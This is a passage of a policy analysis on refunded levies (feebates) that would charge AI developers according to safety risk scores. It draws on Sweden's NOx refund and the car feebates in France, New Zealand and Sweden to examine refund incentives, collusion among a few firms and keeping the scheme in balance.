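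The United States sees itself as racing China, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that its policymakers reject rules that would slow only American firms. They also argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. A refunded levy comes close to doing this for the average developer, which pays nothing on balance, though developers with the worst scores would still pay more than they got back.

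A levy would also reward developers for doing more than the law requires, as the Swedish charge did for plants that already met their emission limits. Developers could choose how to lower their scores, so the government would not have to pick the best safeguards.

Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. A feebate might not fit that process easily, because reconciliation is meant for measures that change the budget, and this feebate would pay out nearly everything it collected.

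### Proposals so far

The idea of charging AI companies by risk dates back to at least 2019, when *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* proposed guarantee funds that companies would pay into in advance, with riskier ones paying more.

Eyal and Arbel propose combining tax credits with penalties, according to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki. Developers would receive credits for spending on safety research, modelled on an American credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Buyers would get a credit for AI products that meet recognised safety standards. Developers that deployed systems with preventable risks would pay a surcharge, and those whose systems failed badly would have to return earlier credits. The government would spend the penalties on independent research and better safety benchmarks.

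The plan has both a charge and a reward, but their sizes aren't linked, and the money from penalties doesn't go to safer developers. Like Norway's fund, the research credit rewards spending instead of results. Narotzki says Eyal and Arbel accept that safety is hard to measure, but argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour work on capabilities. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them later.

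Trout's is the most detailed scheme that returns money to the industry. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain amount of compute. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including developers, would regularly be surveyed on how likely those disasters are. To encourage honest answers, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to give an answer and 20% do, that answer earns a reward. Developers would still gain by understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

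The fees would then help fund safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. The formula adds the square roots of a project's contributions and squares the sum to set its total funding. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets $4 million in total, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets $16 million, of which $12 million comes from public funds.

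This is closer to Norway's fund than to a feebate, since developers get help with research costs but no reward for being safer than their rivals. The fee could also repeat a flaw that Trout finds in American nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to take more care. A fee that depended only on compute would give AI developers no reason to either. A developer's safeguards could lower its fee only if experts judged each developer's safeguards separately.

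In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) comes closest to proposing a tax on a safety score. He proposes indices of harms such as false statements, copyright infringement, racial bias and bad medical advice, modeled on the ESG ratings that score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The tax on each AI program's income would depend on its results on these indices. He does not describe a rebate.

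Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a rebate without a tax. Axios (2025) reports that companies would get a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development if they spent more than in the previous year and published their findings. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) also requires a published safety policy and recommends that the credit expire after ten years. Requiring companies to spend more each year reduces payments for work they would have done anyway, but a fast-growing company might qualify every year without changing its plans.

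*AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a safety deposit that a developer would get back if its model caused no problems, much like a bottle deposit. A year after Michigan introduced its bottle deposit, people were returning 95% of their bottles. But the incentive to prevent rare AI disasters would be small. If a developer with a $1 billion deposit cut the chance of an incident from 2% to 1%, it would gain only about $10 million on average. It would also have a reason to hide incidents. A shop can check that a bottle has come back, but a year without incidents doesn't show that a model is safe, because a risky model can also go a year without one.

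Charges for actual harm also work badly when developers are too optimistic. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a developer that considers its product less dangerous than the rest of society does. Because the developer expects to cause little harm, it expects to pay little, and the charge doesn't restrain it enough. A tax set in advance can correct the decision on full release, but it may lead to too much early testing on users. One likely reason is that the developer expects the test results to reassure the regulator and lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a regulator that can require a limited trial and then approve or forbid full release. A feebate has the same advantage as a tax set in advance, but it can't forbid a release.

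The LessWrong forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* also reports finding no concrete proposal for using taxes to make developers bear AI risk. Trout's and Avi-Yonah's schemes would do that, but neither is a feebate.

### Which harms suit a tax

Faivre and Cen think a corrective tax should fall on something measurable and closely tied to the harm, such as a data centre's use of water and electricity. They consider privacy loss and discrimination poor candidates, because pricing them implies that some amount of either is acceptable. For catastrophic risk, they suggest taxing the excess or windfall profits of the companies that gain most from large models. They concede that such taxes don't price particular harms. Two equally profitable developers would pay the same tax even if one had much better safeguards.

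Their closest idea to a rebate is a lower tax for firms whose systems do well on benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. An exemption with a single pass mark rewards only developers that can reach the mark, and gives them no reason to exceed it. A feebate rewards every improvement, but it requires scores that are reliable across the whole scale, while an exemption requires them to be reliable only at the pass mark.

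Faivre and Cen also warn that firms may treat a tax as a moral licence to carry on as before. This is most worrying for harms that no payment can undo. Legal minimums alongside the levy, like those Sweden kept, would partly answer this objection, because developers could not pay to be exempt from them. But a rich developer that met the minimum could still decide the charge was worth paying, and a refunded levy puts no limit on the industry's total risk.

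### When buyers already pay for safety

A levy is less necessary if customers reward safety themselves. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* gives examples both ways from the history of cars. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in a 1956 safety campaign and gained no competitive edge. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt and let competitors use the design, and it went on to become one of the world's best-known car brands.

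*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the firm's reputation suffers and the firm pays any fine.

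The firms therefore have their own reason to pay for safety, and they spend more if accidents cost them more or the market is larger. Competition makes them spend more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider bears none of the accident costs, but it also invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. It receives only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

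A simple case of the model leaves out the provider's own training and assumes that doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents. A firm that collects k examples pays B/k for accidents and λ × k for data, where B reflects the cost of accidents and λ is the cost of one example. Its total cost is lowest at k = √(B/λ), so the firm collects twice as much data if fines quadruple B or if a subsidy covers three quarters of λ.

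| Policy (no policy = 100) | Safety data | Accidents | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fines that quadruple the cost of an accident | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Subsidy for 75% of the cost of data | 200 | 50 | 50 |

Both policies make the product equally safe, but the fines double the firm's costs, while the subsidy halves them at the state's expense. This matches Tsoy's more general result that fines raise safety and reduce profits, while subsidies raise both but require public money. Tsoy doesn't model refunded fines. In this example, fines make up 75 of the 200 in the second row, so returning them to the firms in equal shares would reduce the average cost to 125. With many firms, each would still have nearly the same reason to avoid accidents. Tsoy does suggest that taxes on the industry could partly fund a subsidy to the provider, which would be a kind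 of levy and rebate.

The model excludes catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. It can explain why companies try to prevent rude or unreliable answers, which annoy their customers. But it gives little reason to expect companies to be as careful with an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would not be customers. A levy would therefore add most if its score focused on harms that buyers don't notice or don't suffer.

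### Who is covered

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Trout would cover anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold. Companies could avoid either rule by staying just below the cutoff or splitting into smaller firms. They could also further train an existing model and argue that they hadn't developed it. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill unrelated to safety, would tax "systemically important AI activity", a term companies would have an incentive to interpret narrowly. Faivre and Cen suggest holding firms to their own advertising, so that a company that markets an AI product can't deny having one for tax purposes.

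Treating companies under common ownership as one would prevent the simplest ways of splitting a company to avoid the levy. The refund would also help, since an average developer would gain little by leaving the scheme. But developers with bad scores, the ones a regulator most needs to keep in the scheme, would still want to leave.

### What the score is multiplied by

Every candidate for the measure of size misses something.

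| Measure of size | What it misses | How a developer could understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Models that a company gives away or uses only internally | Bundle AI with other products and assign most of the price to those |
| Training compute | Risk that depends on how many people use the model | Build on another company's model, or train abroad and not report it |
| Tokens or other use | Training, and models not yet released | Redefine the token, or sell access in some other unit |

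Lawmakers have considered some of these measures for other purposes. A House proposal would tax AI companies on tokens or revenue if the technology causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) rejects tokens partly because providers can redefine them, and favours a levy on the value of AI sold within the country. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, stress the difference between taxing final AI services and taxing investment in productive capital. A charge on training compute falls on investment. Trout's version of this charge adjusts for better algorithms so that a developer can't train an equally capable model for a lower fee, but a government agency must estimate the adjustment.

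Unlike an ordinary tax, a feebate gives developers with good scores a reason to exaggerate their size, because larger developers receive larger rebates. Two developers could buy services from each other to raise their revenue, or one could run useless queries to raise its token count. Revenue from unrelated domestic customers is probably the hardest measure to overstate or understate, but it would need a supplement to cover powerful models that earn nothing.

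### What to score, who scores and how often

A score for the whole developer fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, but a company could improve it by releasing many harmless models alongside a dangerous one. Weighting each model's score by its use would limit this gain, though a rarely used model can still be very dangerous. Avi-Yonah would tax each program separately and have owners put each one in its own company. An owner could then charge that company so much for computing that it had no taxable income. The separate company would also have few assets to pay for harm, which would make the liability problem worse. If the score applied to a model, a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. Individual safeguards are the easiest to inspect, but a developer could install one and later weaken it.

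The choice of scorer matters as much. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, suggests that the US tax authority could build on its experience of judging research claims. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to tell real safety work from a superficial imitation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, which would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under a levy, developers would look for the most lenient certifier, so the government would do better to assign the scorer and pay it from the proceeds. Trout's expert survey is open to collusion, which he would deter with heavy fines and rewards for whistleblowers. All these arrangements also require scores that are reliable enough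 to base a tax on.

Trout suggests a yearly survey, with the fee scale fixed until the next one. Fixed fees help developers plan, but a developer could release a riskier model just after the survey or loosen its filters between tests. The regulator could score every major release and make unannounced checks between releases. It could also correct past payments when it discovers a problem, as Sweden does for up to six years.

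### Open-weight and foreign developers

Open-weight models are a hard case because anyone can download and run them. The developer earns nothing from most copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Faivre and Cen mention exempting open-weight models as an option in a tax on AI profits. In a safety levy, an exemption would encourage developers with bad scores to publish their models' weights and earn money from hosting or support instead. A one-off charge at release, based on training compute, would close that loophole, but the developer would have to pay it before anyone knew how widely people would use the model.

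Avi-Yonah would tax foreign developers based on where their users are, because companies can easily move servers and staff. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* similarly finds that a levy on value recognised at home raises the same revenue wherever the servers are. Owners could still route licence fees through a low-tax country, so the levy would need rules against shifting profits.

The regulator would also need access to a foreign developer's models to score them. If the developer refused, the regulator could assign it a bad default score, much as Swedish plants without an approved monitor pay the charge on a high assumed level of emissions. This would work only if the developer had customers or assets within the government's reach. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that a domestic AI tax makes untaxed foreign models more attractive. A refund weakens this objection for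 the average domestic developer, but not for one with a bad score. Its customers could switch to a free foreign model that might be no safer.

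## Whether refunds keep their force when there are only a few firms

A firm that makes up a large part of a refund scheme gets back much of what it pays, so the charge gives it less reason to improve. This hardly matters in Sweden, where the scheme divides the refund among hundreds of boilers. For the leading AI developers, the refund would remove between about a tenth and four fifths of the incentive, depending on the developer and on how the scheme measures size. Firms in a small group would also have more reason to keep their safety methods secret and a better chance of agreeing not to compete on safety.

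### The firm's share of its own refund

Suppose a Swedish plant with 1% of total output emits one more kilogram of NOx. It pays 50 kronor into the refund pot and gets 1% of that, or half a krona, back, so the kilogram costs it 49.50 kronor. A plant with 40% of output would get 20 kronor back and pay a net 30.

For the general case, write s for a firm's share of output, q/Q. When the firm lowers its intensity e by one unit, the group's average ē falls by s, so the gap between them shrinks by only 1 − s. For each unit of output, the firm's net payment falls by

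t × (1 − s)

Plant B in the first section produced a quarter of the output. Its new equipment cut its charge by 250,000 kronor but its net payment by only 187,500 kronor, or 75% of the cut in its charge.

Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, derives this result and notes that, in the extreme case, a monopolist gets everything back and has no incentive to cut emissions. She puts the largest Swedish producer at about 2% of the pool, while the largest owner's share in any year, given earlier, was 12%. The owner's share is the relevant one because a company with several boilers collects the refund on all of them. Even with a 12% share, an owner still has 44 kronor of the 50-kronor incentive.

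Unequal shares also make the same total cut in emissions more expensive. At a charge of 50 kronor per kilogram, a firm with 60% of output stops cutting once the next kilogram would cost more than 20 kronor, while a firm with 10% continues until it would cost more than 45. The small firm then pays up to 45 kronor per kilogram for cuts that the large one could make for little more than 20.

Fischer models two firms that sell the same product, each choosing its output while taking the other's as given (Cournot competition). Both can cut emissions at the same cost, but one may produce more cheaply and so have a larger market share. She compares the refund with a subsidy per unit of output that the firms regard as fixed. Both firms emit the same amount per unit of output under the fixed subsidy, but under the refund the larger firm emits more per unit than the smaller one, and total output and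 emissions are higher for the same charge.

Doubling the charge restores the lost incentive if the two firms are identical, but no single rate does so for both if they differ. The government can still raise the rate until average emissions intensity matches the level under a fixed subsidy, but output and total emissions stay higher than under that subsidy. In the published article of the same title, Fischer (2011) concludes that overall costs are higher too.

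A firm has a slightly stronger incentive to be clean if it chooses its equipment before its output, because a lower net charge then helps it take sales from its rival. For two identical firms, the incentive rises from 8/16 to 9/16 of the charge. AI developers also train a model before they sell it, so the same correction might apply to them, but it is too small to change the conclusion.

### When large firms produce too little

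A refund subsidizes output, which can be useful if a few large firms hold back production to keep prices high. A pollution tax without a refund makes them produce even less. Sterner lists oligopoly, a market with few sellers, among the situations that suit a refund. But Sterner's equations contain the factor 1 − s, where s is a firm's share of output, so a larger firm has less incentive to cut emissions.

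*Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes* (Gersbach and Requate, 2004) works out when this argument holds. If firms are too small to affect the market price, a refund does harm. If a few identical firms hold back output, a tax refunded by market share can produce the ideal result and pay for itself, provided the damage from pollution is greater than the loss from the firms' market power.

Suppose one more unit of output does $10 of damage and the firms' market power adds $4 to its price. After a $10 tax, the price is $4 above the full cost to society. A subsidy of $4 a unit corrects that, and the tax easily covers it. Returning the whole $10 would make the price $6 too low, so the ideal refund is only partial. If market power added $12 instead, the tax could not fund the subsidy needed. Fischer makes the related criticism that the size of a full refund depends on how much the firms pollute,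 not on how far they hold back output, and too large a subsidy can be worse than none.

The result is also weaker when firms can do more than change their output. *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes*, an earlier working paper by Gersbach and Requate, finds that a refund by market share can be ideal if pollution is proportional to output, but is only second-best if firms can also clean up in the short run. The 2004 article restores the ideal result by also basing the refund on each firm's share of investment in clean technology. An AI levy would be in the harder situation, because its purpose is to change safeguards separately from output.

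AI developers probably aren't holding back much output anyway. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic made only a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). This evidence is not conclusive, because a developer with large training costs can make little profit and still charge far more than it costs to answer one more query. But it makes market power a weak reason for choosing a refund here.

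### How much incentive the leading developers would keep

Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though The Straits Times cautions that the two have counted revenue differently. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives each chatbot's share of web visits to the seven largest, which serves here as the measure of use. The table applies the formula to both revenue and use. The revenue columns assume that the scheme covers only Anthropic and OpenAI.

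| Developer | Share of revenue | Incentive left | Share of web visits | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 37% | 11.7% | 88% |
| OpenAI | 37% | 63% | 56.6% | 43% |
| Google | not included | – | 24.7% | 75% |

Anthropic would have a weaker incentive than OpenAI if refunds were based on revenue, but a stronger one if they were based on web visits.

Adding other companies would preserve more of the incentive. If the rest of the industry earned half as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, Anthropic's share would fall to 42% and OpenAI's to 25%, leaving them 58% and 75% of the incentive. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated similar shares. *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend* (Bowling, 2026) reports that estimate as 40% of business spending on access to language models for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. With those shares, the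 three companies would keep 60%, 73% and 79% of the incentive.

Usage figures vary much more. Web visits leave out apps, which account for 83% of ChatGPT's use according to Graphite's *Five Percent*. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate for app and web sessions combined in September 2026. ChatGPT had more than 81% of the total for six chatbots, and no rival had 10%. If refunds followed that share, OpenAI would keep less than a fifth of the incentive. By monthly users, ChatGPT's share at the end of May was 46.4%, according to InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026), which would leave OpenAI with 54% of the incentive. None of these figures counts tokens, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that the same number of sessions can involve far more processing.

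A firm's share is calculated only among firms inside the scheme, so a national levy could be weaker than a global one. ChatGPT has 62.9% of web visits in the United States and 68.2% in Britain. A levy that refunded firms in proportion to domestic web visits would leave OpenAI with 37% of the full incentive in the United States and 32% in Britain.

### What a firm loses when a rival improves

The Swedish refund gives plants a reason to keep know-how secret, as an earlier section described. How strong that reason is depends on the size of the rival. If firm j lowers its intensity by one unit, the average falls by j's share, s_j, and firm i's bill rises by

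t × q_i × s_j

When plant B cut its intensity by 50 kilograms per GWh, plant A lost 62,500 kronor. If B had produced 1% of the pool's output instead of 25%, A would have lost 2,500 kronor. Few plant managers would withhold a method for cutting emissions from one other plant to avoid a loss that small, though the loss would grow if the method spread to every plant.

In a hypothetical AI example, four developers are subject to the levy from the last section, which charges 0.1% of revenue for each point of a risk score. Their revenue-weighted average score is 40.

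| Developer | Revenue | Share | Score | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | $20 billion | 40% | 30 | receives $200 million |
| X | $15 billion | 30% | 45 | pays $75 million |
| Y | $10 billion | 20% | 50 | pays $100 million |
| Z | $5 billion | 10% | 45 | pays $25 million |

Suppose W discovers a training method that lowers a firm's score by 10 points. If only W uses the method, it gains $120 million. If W shares it with X, that gain falls to $60 million, and if W shares it with all three rivals, the gain falls to zero.

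Licensing the method to X would cost W $60 million and save X $105 million, so a fee between those amounts would leave both better off. But their joint gain of $45 million would come entirely from Y and Z, whose bills would rise. If W and X were the only developers in the scheme, there would be no joint gain, so no licence fee could benefit them both.

In *On Refunding of Emission Taxes and Technology Diffusion*, Coria and Mohlin (2017) find a similar pattern in a model of how firms adopt cleaner equipment. A refund can speed up adoption if firms are too small to influence its size, but if they can influence it, adoption may be faster or slower than under a plain tax.

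W would also gain $60 million if X's score got 10 points worse. It could lobby for tests on which X does badly, or hire away X's safety staff. If W's researchers found a way around X's misuse filters, W would have a financial reason to report it to the scorer instead of warning X privately. Such reports could be useful when the flaw is real, since outsiders would learn of it and X would have to fix it. But W would also have a reason to exaggerate, and the scorer would have to investigate every complaint.

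### Agreeing not to improve

The payments add up to zero whatever the average is, so developers as a group gain nothing from the levy by becoming safer. Suppose each of the four can take 10 points off its score at a cost of 0.5% of its revenue. Any one of them would gain by doing this alone. W, for example, would spend $100 million and save $120 million. But if all four do it, every payment is the same as before, and together they have spent $250 million.

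The public gets safer models for that money, which is the aim of the levy, but the developers would have been better off if they had all agreed to do nothing. A plain tax does not have this weakness, because the same improvement would save the four developers $500 million in tax, so even a cartel would make it.

Such an agreement would be nearly impossible to organise among hundreds of plants, but four developers could manage it more easily. W would gain only $20 million by breaking the agreement, and the others would see from the published scores that it had done so. Authorities could punish an explicit deal under competition law, but they would find it difficult to prove one if each developer waited for the others to move first. An industry body could reach much the same result by declaring that an expensive safeguard was not yet practical.

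### Four ways to restore the incentive

The table compares four changes to the scheme, using developer W as the example.

| Design | Incentive W keeps | W's loss if X improves by 10 points | State's balance at present scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 60% | $60 million | zero |
| Refund that leaves out the firm's own payment | 100% | $100 million | pays $73 million |
| Higher rates for larger firms | 100% | $86 million | zero |
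| Pool four times as large | 90% | $15 million | zero |
| Pivot point fixed at 40 | 100% | nothing | zero, until scores change |

Under the first remedy, the regulator compares each developer with the average of the others. W's own score no longer affects its refund, so W keeps the full incentive. The other three average about 46.7, and W receives $333 million instead of $200 million. In general, this rule divides each firm's ordinary net payment by 1 − s, which increases big firms' payments the most. The scheme runs a deficit when the big firms are safer, as here, and a surplus when they are riskier. It balances if the firms are the same size.

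The rule also makes secrecy more attractive, because each rival now makes up a larger part of the average W has to beat. It does nothing to discourage collusion, since payments still don't change when all firms improve equally.

Higher rates for larger firms can restore the incentive without a deficit. The regulator divides each firm's rate by 1 − s, so W pays about 0.17% of revenue per point and Z about 0.11%, and then refunds all the money by revenue as before. The drawback is unfairness. X and Z both score 45, but X would pay $112 million while Z would receive $34 million. Payments would also depend on where the scale's zero is set, which they don't in an ordinary feebate. Subtracting 20 from every score would make Z pay a small amount instead of receiving money.

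These rates would also need constant revision. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 78.0% in July 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, so OpenAI's multiplier would have dropped from about 4.5 to 2.2 in ten months. Revenue shares change quickly too. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's only in the second quarter of 2026, and by late November its annual run rate was $81 billion to OpenAI's roughly $70 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic therefore had 54% of the two firms' combined run rate, down from 63% of their combined third-quarter revenue. A developer could also lower its own rate by splitting in two unless the rules treated both halves as one firm.

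Bontems (2018), in *Refunding Emissions Taxes*, arrives at individual terms for a different reason. He studies a competitive industry, in which no firm has market power, and asks whether a mix of emission fee, output subsidy and abatement subsidy can reproduce the results of a plain tax while returning the money to firms. One set of rates usually can if the firms are identical, but if they differ, each type of firm needs its own output subsidy. The regulator then has to know a good deal about firms' costs, which AI developers would have a strong incentive to misreport.

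Fischer attributes firms' small shares in Sweden's scheme to the range of industries it covers, from food and paper to metals and waste incineration. To reduce W's share from 40% to 10%, the AI scheme would need to cover another $150 billion of revenue, perhaps by including cloud providers and companies that build products on other firms' models.

Many of those companies would probably impose much less risk than a leading developer. If their average score were 10, the pool's average would fall from 40 to 17.5. W, the safest of the four developers, would go from receiving $200 million to paying $250 million. Together, the four would pay the newcomers $1.1 billion a year. The scheme would still balance, but for developers it would be close to a plain tax. Those with good scores would no longer support it. Scores would also have to be comparable between a company that trains models and one that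 only sells an app.

New developers would also widen the pool, and a refund may attract them. Bontems cites Cato's proposal for an entry tax or licence, because a refund can draw too many firms into a polluting industry. In AI, more competitors would strengthen each developer's incentive but might increase the total risk.

Fixing the pivot point in advance is the only one of the four remedies that deals with all three problems. With the pivot at 40, W saves the full $200 million from a 10-point improvement, whatever its share. W loses nothing by helping X, and X can't raise W's bill. Even a cartel of all four developers would want to improve, since together they would spend $250 million and gain $500 million.

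The state would pay that $500 million. If scores got 10 points worse, it would collect the same amount instead. A government could limit its losses by lowering the pivot after a good year, but Fischer warns that firms may not treat a subsidy as fixed once they know the government wants the scheme to balance. A large developer that expects this year's progress to lower next year's pivot would again lose part of its reward, but at a later date.

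## Whether the pivot point can be set and kept in balance

Sweden's NOx refund always balances because the agency calculates the average afterwards. When a pivot point is fixed in advance, the state has to cover any shortfall. France, New Zealand and Sweden all announced the terms of their car feebates in advance so that buyers would know the price. None of them kept fees and rebates in balance.

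### Why success empties the fund

Let t be the rate per gram, N the number of cars sold, ē their average emissions and p the pivot. The state's balance is

t × N × (ē − p)

Suppose a government charges €50 per gram and sets the pivot at 150 grams, the average it expects. If people buy 300,000 cars in a year and those cars average 145 grams, the government loses €75 million. Each further one-gram drop in the average costs it another €15 million a year until it lowers the pivot.

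The problem is worse when the cleanest cars receive large rebates. Suppose every electric car earns a €6,000 rebate, funded by a flat fee on all other cars. When one new car in ten is electric, nine buyers share the cost of each rebate, so a fee of €667 is enough. The fee has to rise to €6,000 when half of new cars are electric, and to €24,000 when four in five are.

Sweden's economic research institute, Konjunkturinstitutet, used this problem to argue for ending the Swedish scheme. In 2021 the buyer of an electric car received 70,000 kronor. By the method in the institute's *Skärpt miljöstyrning i bonus–malus-systemet* (2021), an average new petrol car would have brought in about 24,000 kronor in extra tax over three years, even after a proposed increase. It would therefore have taken about three petrol cars to pay for one electric car. The institute concluded that the share of clean cars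 can't, by definition, rise in a self-financing scheme. That goes too far, because the scheme can still pay for itself as the share grows if the government keeps raising the fee or cutting the rebate.

### France's deficits and the problem with steps

France's scheme cost the state about €285 million in 2008, according to D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues. At 2007 market shares, fees would have averaged about €255 per car sold and rebates about €149, so the government seems to have left some room for buyers to change their habits. But by early 2009 nearly half of new cars qualified for the €700 rebate, and that rebate alone averaged almost €350 per car sold.

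The government had announced from the start that it would lower the emission thresholds by 5 grams every two years, so carmakers could plan. It did so in January 2010, but this was too little to restore the balance, so it also cut the rebates, which it had not announced in advance. *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy*, from the clean transport research group ICCT, roughly estimates that France lost an average of €300 million a year over the first three years. Yearly adjustments then brought fees and rebates closer together, but the balance did not last. Conte and colleagues report a surplus of €375 million in 2018 and a deficit of €604 million in 2024. They note that each rule change affected new groups of buyers, who could react very differently from earlier buyers.

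Part of the early loss came from the steps in the schedule. In 2008 a car that emitted 121 grams earned €200 and one that emitted 120 grams earned €700, a €500 difference for one gram. Cutting a car's emissions from 140 grams to 131 earned nothing. A straight-line schedule through the midpoints of the €700 rebate band and the €750 fee band would have paid about €20 for every gram cut.

According to the ICCT, carmakers soon learned to design cars that scored just below a step in the official test, so rebates rose quickly while emissions fell only a little. This can't explain much of the first year's deficit, because the shift across steps that year came mostly from buyers choosing different cars rather than carmakers redesigning them.

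France gradually made the steps smaller, and in 2017 it replaced them with a continuous fee for cars emitting between 126 and 190 grams. Every gram in that range changed the fee, so carmakers had no reason to stop just below a threshold. Regulators could also adjust the scheme by changing only the pivot and the rate. But a continuous fee doesn't keep a scheme in balance by itself, as the 2024 deficit shows.

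### New Zealand's Clean Car Discount

New Zealand began paying rebates on electric and plug-in hybrid cars in July 2021. In April 2022 it extended them to other low-emission vehicles and began charging for vehicles that emitted 192 grams or more. The scheme was supposed to break even over ten years, with a repayable government grant of about NZ$302 million to start it and cover temporary shortfalls.

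By the end of 2022 the scheme had paid out $312 million and collected $108 million, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Supplementary Analysis Report* (2023). Some of this gap was deliberate, since rebates started nine months before charges. But the ministry expected at least $369 million in rebates and at most $145 million in charges in 2023, which would exhaust the grant by mid-year.

As an automatic safeguard, rebates would stop if the money ran out and resume once charges had refilled the fund. Buyers could not queue for later payment. Officials wanted to avoid this because they expected sales of clean cars to stall and then surge, and they worried about people who had already ordered a car and were counting on the rebate. They also thought the public accepted the charges because of an implicit "off-setting contract", in which the money went to people who bought cleaner cars. Charges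 without rebates would appear to break that contract.

In July 2023 the government instead lowered the charge threshold from 192 grams to 150 and raised the maximum charge on a new vehicle from $5,175 to $6,900. It also restricted rebates to vehicles that emitted no more than about 100 grams and added $100 million to the grant. interest.co.nz's *Most plugless hybrids and petrol cars to be dropped from government rebate* reports that the government had planned a similar restriction on rebates for 2025 but brought it forward because the money was running out.

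The changes brought the scheme much closer to balance. Figures from the NZ Herald imply that fees covered 39% of rebates up to mid-May 2023 and about 76% from then until the end of November. But the short notice left many importers with hybrids that no longer qualified for a rebate and petrol cars that now carried a charge. In May the association of new-vehicle importers had strongly wanted the scheme to continue for several more years. By the end of the year importers generally supported ending it, according to the Office of the Minister of Transport's *Ending the Clean Car Discount Scheme*. The minister was arguing for repeal and relied on public statements, so he may have overstated importers' support for repeal.

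A newly elected government ended the scheme on 31 December 2023. Over its life, the scheme paid $617 million in rebates and collected $297 million in fees, according to NZTA's *The Clean Car Discount ended on 31 December 2023*. The grant covered the difference.

Keeping the scheme would have required much tighter terms. The Ministry of Transport's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) assumed that from 2027 charges would apply to all petrol and diesel vehicles and to all hybrids except small ones. The rebate for a new electric car would fall from $7,015 to $1,150 by 2029, and officials doubted that such small rebates would be effective or needed. Even so, the minister's paper estimated that repeal would add 1.1 to 2.2 million tonnes of emissions by 2050.

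### Sweden's bonus–malus on cars

Sweden's car scheme, which began in July 2018, paid the buyer of an electric car 60,000 kronor and charged extra vehicle tax for three years on new petrol and diesel cars that emitted more than 95 grams. The Swedish finance ministry's memorandum *Skärpt miljöstyrning i bonus–malus-systemet* (2021) compares the bonuses for each year's new cars with the extra tax on them over the three years.

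| Cars first registered in | Extra tax (billion kronor) | Bonuses (billion kronor) | Balance (billion kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2018 | 0.91 | 0.65 | +0.26 |
| 2019 | 2.96 | 1.66 | +1.30 |
| 2020 | 2.84 | 3.73 | −0.89 |

The scheme was still ahead overall for these years. But Lundberg, Bengtsson and colleagues (2026), in *Charging forward or falling behind?*, report that electric and plug-in hybrid cars rose from 5% of new registrations in 2017 to 43% in 2021, and that the extra tax was continuously too low to pay for the bonuses as sales grew. The state also paid the bonus about six months after the purchase but collected the tax over three years, so it would have needed money up front even if the totals had matched. Krishnamurthy, Daniel and Hart (2025), in *Utvärdering av den svenska bonus–malus-politiken*, note that buyers often waited much longer for the bonus, though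 all who qualified were eventually paid.

In April 2021 the government lowered the tax threshold to 90 grams but also raised the bonus for electric cars to 70,000 kronor. In June 2022 it lowered the threshold again, to 75 grams. It also planned to cut the bonus to 50,000 kronor in January 2023 as part of a package of changes. The package would save about a billion kronor a year, according to Miljödepartementet's *Remiss av ändringar i förordningen om klimatbonusbilar* (2022).

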